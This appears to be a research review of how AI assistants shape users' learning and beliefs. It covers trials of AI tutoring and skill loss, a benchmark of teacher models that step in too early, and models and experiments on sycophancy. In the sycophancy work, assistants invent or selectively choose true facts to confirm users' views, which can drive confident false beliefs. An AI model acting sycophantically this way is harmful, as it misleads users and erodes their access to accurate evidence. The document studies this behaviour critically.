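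Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and the algorithm can show only one per patient. Test 1 has a true weight of 1, which the doctor knows. Test 2 is useless, with a true weight of 0, but the doctor gives it a weight of 1. If the algorithm always shows test 1, the doctor assumes that test 2 would have come out half as high and adds that to the estimate. The average squared error is 0.25 per patient, and the doctor never discovers the mistake. If the algorithm always shows test 2, the doctor learns that it is useless but never sees test 1, and the average squared error settles at 0.75 per patient.

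If the doctor learns from a single use, the algorithm can do much better by showing test 2 once, which adds an error of 1.75, and test 1 from then on, which adds none. The best fixed policy accumulates an error of 25 after 100 patients and 250 after 1,000, while the total for the policy that switches stays at 1.75.

Guan and colleagues prove that fixed policies can fail in this way whenever any of the tests are correlated and the algorithm can't show them all. In the worst case, the best fixed policy's error is at least $c\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest achievable error, for some positive constant $c$, so the ratio grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

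Fixed policies can also be suboptimal in less extreme cases. Suppose two tests matter equally, the doctor initially gives both no weight, and each use of a test halves the doctor's error about its weight. Alternating between the tests then beats always showing the same one if their correlation exceeds 0.36 at $\gamma = 0.9$, or 0.12 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The best policy starts with a varied selection and eventually settles on one set of tests. In simulations by Guan and colleagues, stronger correlations made the varied period longer. They did not test the policy with people, and their model assumes that a doctor learns about a test only by seeing its result. This finding gives an assistant a reason to vary what it comments on early on when working with the analyst. If it comments only on sales figures and never on returns, the analyst may keep a false belief about returns that still affects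 how they interpret sales.

### Advice and the user's own search

An analyst can check the advice they receive, but receiving it may lead them to check less. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort. In their model, advice never lowers average decision quality if the world can be in only two states, such as a patient being ill or healthy, but it can if there are three or more.

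In one example, a treatment has a benefit of 1 for low-risk patients (30% of the total), a benefit of 3 for severe cases (10%), and a loss of 3 for the remaining 60%. Treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, while treating only those who benefit would gain 0.6, so a clinician has good reason to order tests. Advice can make the clinician confident enough to stop testing even when more tests would have led to a better choice. The clinician may still benefit overall by saving effort, while patients receive worse treatment on average. In such cases, making the advice somewhat more informative can lower decision quality before further improvements raise it.

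The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out whatever the clinician would have learned from the tests. Battu (2026) models a longer-lasting effect in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*. In Battu's model, people develop a wider range of ideas while they work alone, at a rate $r$. Help fixes their attention on the solution it supplies, more strongly if they have few ideas of their own, and this fixation fades at a rate $d$. If one group has help for a period $L$ and then works alone for the same period, while another group does the reverse, the group that had help first ends up with $e^{(r-d)L}$ times as much fixation.

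At $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$ per week, four weeks of drafts followed by four weeks of working alone would leave the analyst with about five times as much fixation as the reverse order. If fixation faded faster than new ideas formed, early help would do less harm than late help. Battu has not tested the model on people. Battu also notes that quick agreement on one procedure may be desirable in an emergency.

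### How early language models step in

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, studied when language models choose to help. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, has 1,500 problems split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the student and wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each played the teacher. The teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could wait or send one message, after which the student continued from that point.

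Without help, the student solved 43% of the problems. The teacher models stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning on average. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often. Telling the models to intervene only when truly necessary gave similar results.

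In a second condition, the teachers saw the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right before deciding. They stepped in on 54% of problems and chose a point 56% of the way through. They intervened on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved, which implies that they still helped with more than nine in ten of its failures. Much of the excess help therefore seems to come from uncertainty about whether the student will succeed, which an assistant also faces with a real user.

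When teachers didn't know the outcome, 25.5% of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of 20 percentage points. Knowing the outcome raised the net gain to 30 points. On code problems, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message than when it could continue reasoning. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages often gave the solution away.

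They also tested transfer on 300 new problems, each requiring the same skill as an earlier one. The student could see the earlier problem and the teacher's help with it. Compared with seeing neither, this changed its accuracy by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, and none of these changes was a reliable improvement. Seeing the earlier problem without the help made just as little difference, so this student may not benefit from worked examples. Its underlying network also stayed fixed during the test, whereas a person's memory would change. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would learn from such help.

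For comparison, 50 people acted as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, and half of these people knew the outcome in advance. The table compares people and models without that knowledge.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Share of reasoning seen first | 24% | 74% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 72% | 37% |
| Messages revealing the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |
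| Messages coming close to the solution | 45.1% | 29.7% |

Knowing the outcome barely changed how often people intervened. They sometimes wrote to a successful student to offer praise or point out a flawed step, so an intervention on a solved problem isn't always a mistake. Writing a message also takes effort for people but not for the models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Trials with people

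Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how AI help affected mathematics students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial included nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes and covered four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with plain GPT-4, and a third with a tutor version. The tutor version used teachers' input to give students hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

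During practice, students with the plain version scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

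Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 software developers new to the programming library Trio. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (about 0.74 standard deviations, $p = 0.010$). They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

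Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
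| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants could get answers from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, which probably removed more weak participants from the unaided group.

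The second experiment avoided this by using a test taken before the help began. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant ($p = 0.019$), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The harm therefore seems real but smaller than the first experiment suggested, at least after a session of about 15 minutes.

Guided help can also produce better results than teaching without AI. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. Each of 194 students had one lesson with the tutor and another in class. The tutor took students one step at a time through solutions the instructors had written. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They took a test soon after each lesson, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasted.

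### Why the results differ

These trials compared AI help with different alternatives. In the developer and fraction trials, the unaided groups practised the skill that the test later measured, while the assistant let the others skip that practice. In the physics trial, students learned new material from the tutor instead of in class. An assistant that replaces practice is likely to have a different effect from one that replaces an explanation.

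The kind of help users ask for may also matter. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had access to the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access. Neither of these last two groups received any help, so the difference between them probably reflects the kind of people who chose not to use the assistant. Self-selection may also partly explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, although scores before the help began did not differ significantly.

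Convenience can change how much help people ask for. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with help on request, and then without it again. Making help easier to get led them to request it more often, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. An assistant that offers a full draft before the user has written anything makes help easier still, because the user doesn't have to ask.

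Observational data suggest that the effects also vary between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests. Among recent users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards practice with signs of AI use was associated with better results without AI. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice while others use it to replace practice, though the two groups may also differ in ways the records don't show.

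Most of these studies measured skill within hours or weeks, so they can't show whether the losses grow over years of daily use or disappear after a few days of unaided work.

### Users who want the result

Many users want a finished report rather than a lesson in writing one. An analyst who will always have an assistant may rarely need to write alone, so withholding a draft to help them learn would make the assistant less useful for little benefit. The preference for results can be strong. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of participants used AI where the rules did not allow it, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings.

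The main exception is the skill needed to check the assistant's work. The developers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, and they would need that skill to supervise an assistant that writes the code. The analyst likewise must be able to tell when a draft misstates the sales figures, even if they never write one again.

A request for a complete answer is weak evidence of what a user wants to learn. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same regardless of how many problems they solved, so asking for answers was a reasonable way to finish. The participants might behave differently in a course they had chosen to take. In the coding trial, developers who had the assistant write code and then asked about it began the same way as those who delegated everything. An assistant that classified developers by their first request would have treated the group with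 the best quiz scores the same as a group with some of the worst.

A user's behavior and circumstances are better evidence of whether they want to learn than the request itself. Attempting the task first, asking why a step works, or returning with a similar problem suggests that the user wants to learn the skill. An approaching deadline or a task unlikely to recur suggests that they mainly want the result. None of these signs is conclusive, since a user who wants to learn may also have a deadline.

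The assistant can also ask whether the analyst wants to be able to write such reports alone. Some developers offer separate tutoring modes for users who want to learn. The analyst may want to learn only part of the task, such as building the argument but not formatting the charts. An analyst who said they wanted to learn may also later ask for a finished draft, and a user model can't determine whether the assistant should follow the earlier answer or the later request.

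### What withholding does to later advice

Holding back may also affect whether users listen to advice later. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group learned in advance that the AI would advise selectively, and saw only "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules.

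The effect depended on how much people thought they knew. Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, the share of advice accepted on the last two decisions rose from 38.2% with constant advice to 53.3% with selective advice. Among the others, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among confident users partly to reduced mental effort, because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement.

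The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of withholding advice. When one group saw no advice, the other saw a recommendation for one good option, even if the person had already chosen an equally good one, so confident users may have been reacting to needless disagreement. Participants also never found out whether they or the AI had been right, so the experiment measures willingness to accept advice, not whether anyone learned to decide better.

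Learners are more like the less confident group, for whom selective advice did not increase acceptance. The fraction experiments also suggest that people give up more readily when help disappears without warning. An assistant could instead tell the analyst that it will comment once they have written an outline, and that they can still ask for a full draft. This would give the analyst a reason for the delay and a way around it, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

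## How a user's beliefs change in conversation with an agreeable assistant

How an assistant picks its evidence partly determines whether its advice leaves a user better informed or only surer of what they already thought. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. In its model, the assistant responds to a user's view with examples that fit it, and the user takes these examples for a fair sample of the world. The user has no wish to be proved right and updates correctly given this assumption, so their only mistake is about how the assistant chooses examples.

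### Evidence drawn from the user's own view

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether their manager stops reading after page one (hypothesis S) or reads the whole report (hypothesis R). The analyst gives S a probability of 70%. Each round of conversation has three steps:

1. The analyst states a view $h^*$ with a probability equal to their belief in it, so they state S seven times in ten.
2. The assistant replies with evidence $d$ drawn from $p(d \mid h^*)$, which is the evidence one would expect if the stated view were true.
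3. The analyst treats $d$ as news about the manager and updates with Bayes' rule.

Across many analysts with the same starting belief, the probability of a reply $d$ is

$$P(d) = \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$$

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, because it is how likely the analyst thought $d$ was before seeing it. Averaging the updated belief over all possible replies therefore cancels it:

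$$\sum_d P(d)\,\frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{P(d)} = p(h)\sum_d p(d \mid h) = p(h)$$

The average belief after the reply equals the belief before it. For example, suppose each reply describes a comment the manager once made, and the comment has a 60% chance of being about page one under S and a 40% chance under R. An analyst will hear about a page-one comment 54% of the time, which raises their belief in S from 70% to 77.8%. The rest of the time, their belief falls to 60.9%, so the average is still 70%.

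Individual analysts' beliefs, however, move away from 70%. Over many rounds, the replies follow the same pattern as if someone had picked S or R at the start, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and then supplied honest evidence from a world where that pick was true. So about 70% of analysts end up nearly certain of S and 30% nearly certain of R, whatever the manager really does. If they saw a fair sample of the manager's comments, nearly all analysts would eventually reach the truth.

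The exact balance depends on how analysts choose which view to state in the first step. If they always stated the view they thought more likely, the average belief in S would rise from 70% to 71% after one reply. An agreeable assistant would then strengthen the group's initial leaning.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a variant of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another triple. A natural guess, "even numbers going up by two", is narrower than the true rule, so any triple that fits the guess also fits the rule and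 cannot show that the guess is wrong.

| Version of the chatbot | Triples it gave | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Taken from a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Broke the participant's guess but obeyed the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Left to the chatbot, which also praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
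| Default | Left to the chatbot | 5.9% |

The gap between the random and default versions is large and statistically clear ($p < 0.001$). The evidence for other differences is weaker. The confirming version did not differ significantly from the disconfirming one ($p = 0.143$) or from the default ($p = 0.686$). The default did worse than the disconfirming version in a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$), but the two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. Batista and Griffiths report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate.

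Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 points with the default, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.159$). It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with random triples. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, but this difference in drop-out could hardly explain the gap of more than 60 points between the random and default groups.

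Most of that gap arose because random triples gave people a reason to doubt their guesses, which the default chatbot did not. Little of it came from the default group becoming more certain. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but on average they became less confident in their guesses.

Contradicting the user was only about half as effective as showing random examples. The triple 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two", but it still fits "even numbers going up". An assistant that always looks for a counterexample also chooses its evidence based on what the user thinks, so the user still doesn't get a fair sample.

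### A conversation of a hundred rounds

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modeled longer conversations to explain reports of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had recorded almost 300.

In the model, a user wonders whether a vaccine is safe, which it is. At the start, the user gives this a probability of 50%. Each round then proceeds as follows:

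1. The user states a view, again with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The assistant privately sees two facts. Each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous.
3. With probability $\pi$, the assistant replies sycophantically, reporting whatever most supports the stated view, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
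4. The user updates their belief and begins the next round with it.

The assistant validates whichever view the user states rather than steering them towards a particular one, so a user who wavers will receive support for both sides.

A trusting user thinks that every reply is a randomly chosen fact. Each reply that points towards danger then multiplies the odds of danger by $\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$, and each reply that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. A belief of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so starting from even odds the user needs $n$ more replies for danger than for safety, where

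$$1.5^n \ge 99, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.5} \approx 11.3$$

Eleven net confirming replies bring the user to 98.9%, and twelve bring them to 99.2%.

An impartial assistant rarely produces such a run. When the vaccine is safe, 40% of its replies point towards danger, and the probability that these ever outnumber the reassuring ones by twelve is $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. A sycophantic assistant makes such a run much more likely, because a few alarming facts that come up by chance lead the user to voice more alarm, which the assistant then supports.

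Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This was significantly more common at $\pi = 0.1$ than with an impartial assistant, and at $\pi = 1$ it happened in half of the conversations. They also simulated an assistant that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's view. It misled users less often than the sycophantic one at every value of $\pi$ above zero, so the harm comes from the feedback between user and assistant as well as the false content.

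### Truthful assistants and warned users

To test whether it would help to stop the assistant from inventing things, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophant that can only choose which of the two true facts to report. Trusting users went wrong less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial assistant, even at $\pi = 0.1$.

In the model, an assistant can strengthen a user's false belief just by selecting which true facts to share. When the vaccine is safe, the probability that at least one of two facts points towards danger is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If the assistant always selects a fact that agrees with the user when it can, a user who voices fear will therefore hear a true but alarming fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% without selection. A user who says the vaccine is safe will hear one only 16% of the time, because both facts would have to be alarming. Once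 the user's belief in danger passes about 71%, the true facts they hear will on average push it higher.

This tipping point exists only if the assistant is sycophantic more than about 42% of the time. Below that rate, the replies move the user toward the truth on average, whatever the user believes, and a false conviction also requires bad luck. Chandra and colleagues cite rates of 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for leading models, based on measurements published in 2025.

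The assistant has only two facts to choose from, a number picked for convenience. With ten, it would find at least one that supports a false view 99.4% of the time. On a subject with many published findings, a rule against false statements may therefore do little to restrain a sycophantic assistant.

Another remedy is to warn the user. The warned user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but not how often it does so, and initially considers every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, this user updates their beliefs about both the vaccine and the assistant. The warning made false convictions much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards, they became less common again, because the user easily detects frequent sycophancy and stops relying on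 the replies.

Combining the remedies did not remove the risk. When the assistant stated only true facts but chose which ones to share, warned users were misled more often as $\pi$ increased, and significantly more often than the baseline at $\pi = 0.2$ and above. These selected facts misled warned users more than invented ones did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

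### How often can a warned user go wrong?

With 10,000 simulations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so "significantly more often" does not necessarily mean often. The following upper bound on the risk is this report's own calculation, not a result from Chandra and colleagues.

Let $O_t$ be the warned user's odds of the falsehood against the truth after $t$ replies. A reply $\rho$ multiplies these odds by $P(\rho \mid \text{false}) / P(\rho \mid \text{true})$, where both probabilities take account of the conversation so far and average over how sycophantic the assistant might be. If the user's model of the assistant is right, replies really do occur with probability $P(\rho \mid \text{true})$. The expected odds after the next reply are therefore

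$$\mathbb{E}[O_{t+1}] = O_t \sum_\rho P(\rho \mid \text{true})\,\frac{P(\rho \mid \text{false})}{P(\rho \mid \text{true})} = O_t \sum_\rho P(\rho \mid \text{false}) = O_t$$

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often a martingale that is never negative can climb far above its starting value:

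$$P(O_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{O_0}{c}$$

The user starts at even odds, so $O_0 = 1$, and 99% certainty of the falsehood means $c = 99$. The chance that the user ever becomes that certain is at most 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts.

This limit is an average over the user's prior on sycophancy, and the risk can be higher at particular values of $\pi$. But even if every false conviction happened at values between 0.1 and 0.5, the average risk in that range would be at most 2.5%. Chandra and colleagues are right that a warned ideal reasoner is still vulnerable, but the risk is far below the 50% that a trusting user can face. They point out that even a fraction of a percent would be very many people if a billion used the assistant.

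The limit is weaker for users who already lean towards the falsehood. Someone who starts out 90% sure of it has odds of 9 to 1, so the limit rises to 9 in 99. The limit also fails if the user's model of the assistant is wrong. Suppose the user assumes that the assistant always selects from two true facts, when it really selects from ten. The user will then expect a supporting fact with probability 0.84 if their stated view is true and 0.64 if it is false, so each supporting fact multiplies the odds of that view by about 1.3. Seventeen in a row are enough to take the user from 50% to 99%, and someone who keeps stating the false view has about a 90% chance of receiving them.

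Real users can't know how many facts an assistant left out. Some also continue to spiral after they come to suspect their chatbot of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chat transcripts show this. A general warning that assistants can be sycophantic therefore gives real users much less information than the warned user in the model has.

### Outside the conversation

The user in this model has no other source of information, no friends to ask and no reason to stop before round 100. Each of these omissions affects how far the results apply to people.

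Other sources can offset a selective assistant. If a trusting user is almost certain of the falsehood and a truthful assistant always selects its evidence, 64 of every 100 replies will support the falsehood and 36 the truth, a difference of 28. A hundred randomly chosen facts from elsewhere will favor the truth by 20 on average. One outside fact per reply therefore slows the growth of the user's confidence in the falsehood, and two will usually reverse it. If the assistant invents its evidence, the user needs more than five outside facts per reply to reverse it.

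Stopping early has a less obvious effect. The table compares a trusting user who stops once they are 90% sure of either answer with one who keeps asking indefinitely. These figures are also the author's calculations from the model's rules. Both sycophantic assistants are sycophantic in every reply.

| Assistant | Stops at 90% and is wrong | Keeps asking and at some point is 99% sure of the falsehood |
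|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 8% | 0.8% |
| Truthful but selective | 17% | 15% |
| Invents support | 50% | 50% |

Most users who are misled early recover if they keep asking an impartial assistant, but few do if the assistant is selective. Checking again with the same assistant is therefore a poor safeguard.

Many conversations are too short for this to happen. In the model, a trusting user goes from 50% to about 84% confidence after four confirming replies, and reaching 99% takes at least twelve. However, a single persuasive reply in real life may shift a user's belief much more than one of the model's weak facts does.

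Friends might supply the missing evidence, unless talking to the assistant makes the user less likely to ask them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those with the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 standard deviations, $p = 0.002$). They also expected to have to work harder to be understood by the person they would normally ask (0.18 standard deviations, $p = 0.03$). Both effects are small, and the experiment did not measure whether people went on to talk to that person. Friends may also agree with the user, so they are not always an independent check.

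### Decisions after talking to an assistant

The largest of the 2026 experiments, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found the opposite of a spiral. In it, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to an assistant for about three minutes before deciding.

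The assistant was sycophantic by several measures. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it flattered and agreed with people in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without the assistant, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. Talking to it narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated effect was a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed a marginally significant widening. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

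Another version of the assistant was told to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. With this version, the gap was about the same as without any assistant, so the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit.

These results are hard to fit to a model that weights all evidence equally. Supporting considerations outnumbered opposing ones 1.6 to 1, so if the considerations alone explain the effect, an opposing one must have moved people more than 1.6 times as much as a supporting one. This is plausible because people have usually thought of the reasons for their own leaning and may have missed the reasons against it. They may also discount praise and agreement that they expect from an assistant. In the rule-discovery task, by contrast, the chatbot's triples were the only evidence, and a confirming triple could not show participants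 that they were wrong.

The standard assistant also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. People became more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on those tasks and 0.12 on other tasks. Rising confidence alone is therefore not a sign of harm, and the models give cause for concern only where confidence rises but accuracy does not.

However, few participants can have had much personal stake in these decisions, and the conversations were short. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions that involve identity or self-image. They cite an earlier experiment on four polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but explicitly sycophantic versions sometimes did.

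### Approval and accuracy

Today's assistants may mostly inform people, but training on users' approval could make them more sycophantic if users prefer agreement to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: a standard version with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four got 53% to 54% right. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

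In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others on respect and about half a point lower on satisfaction. It also scored half a point lower than the standard version on trust. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the standard one.

Lower approval did not come with a clear difference in how people's opinions changed. People changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions ($p = 0.671$), and average changes in confidence did not differ significantly either. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the standard one. This difference was significant when the two versions were compared directly, but the overall test across the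 four versions was not significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.056$). Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written, and their final emails were about equally good with every version.

These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the accuracy-first instructions may have made the assistant colder as well as more independent. The studies also disagree about how much sycophancy people want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. People may like about as much agreement as standard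 assistants already give, which would fit all three studies. In that case, training on approval would tend to keep sycophancy near its present level.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Studies of single conversations can't show whether small effects accumulate. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, except for a control group, which had none. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

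The sycophantic group's preference for taking a personal problem to friends and family rather than to the assistant was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale ($p = 0.034$). People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 points compared with 5.70, $p = 0.022$). The satisfaction measure was exploratory, though preregistered.

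Many other measures showed no significant difference from the neutral group, including time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, and intellectual humility. People in the sycophantic group also did not feel significantly more certain of their views after their conversations. This counts against a general spiral of confidence, but it does not directly test the Bayesian models. The topics changed from session to session, and the assistant kept no memory of earlier sessions, so few participants can have returned repeatedly to the same belief.

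The main risk to users' beliefs may therefore come from where they go for advice. In the model, impartial evidence from outside the conversation protects users, and this study suggests that an agreeable assistant can make one source of that evidence slightly less attractive.

### When moving towards the user is warranted

An assistant that never changed its answer in response to a user would also be badly designed. If the analyst mentions that the manager always asks about page six, the assistant should stop assuming that the manager reads only page one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the response moves towards it, and this comes at the cost of accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Dropping the assumption about page one meets only the first two conditions. *Pander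 Score* (2026) treats sycophancy as deference about what is true and measures it on a continuous scale.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an assistant should move. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of one of two possible answers, and the user insists on the other. If users who insist on such questions are right 70% of the time, the odds of the user's answer change from 1 to 9 to

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.26$$

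which is a probability of about 21%. The assistant should become less sure but keep its answer. If the user is an expert who is right 95% of the time on such questions, the probability rises to 68%, and the assistant should change its answer. Sycophancy is movement beyond what the user's evidence supports.

A user's reliability is rarely known so exactly, and it depends on the subject. A user may be guessing even about their own tastes. If an analyst who has never tried an outline says they are "a full-draft person", an assistant that enthusiastically agrees will strengthen a belief that the analyst has almost no evidence for.

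*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) shows that warranted and unwarranted updating are also hard to separate inside current models. The study gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and search tools more often than the user, and when a reliable source and the user backed different wrong answers, they more often sided with the source. The models followed the user about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer. These results suggest that some apparent flattery is too much trust in whatever the conversation contains. But an unsupported claim still moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

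Models that were less likely to defer to users were also less likely to accept good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer a user suggested 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%, even though the suggestion would have corrected the model's wrong first answer on half of the questions. Instructions that reduced deference to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero, which also reduced how often the models accepted corrections from reliable sources. Developers who measure only how often an assistant gives in to users may therefore favor assistants that also reject good evidence.

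Even warranted agreement can mislead a user who doesn't know what it is based on. Suppose the analyst is 70% sure that the manager stops after page one, and the assistant knows nothing about the manager. The assistant reasonably adopts the analyst's estimate and replies that this seems about 70% likely. If the analyst treats the reply as an independent opinion, they will multiply their odds of 7 to 3 by another 7 to 3 and become 84% sure, even though they have learned nothing. The assistant can prevent this by adding that it is relying on the analyst's account.

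## Steering a user through a model of how the user learns

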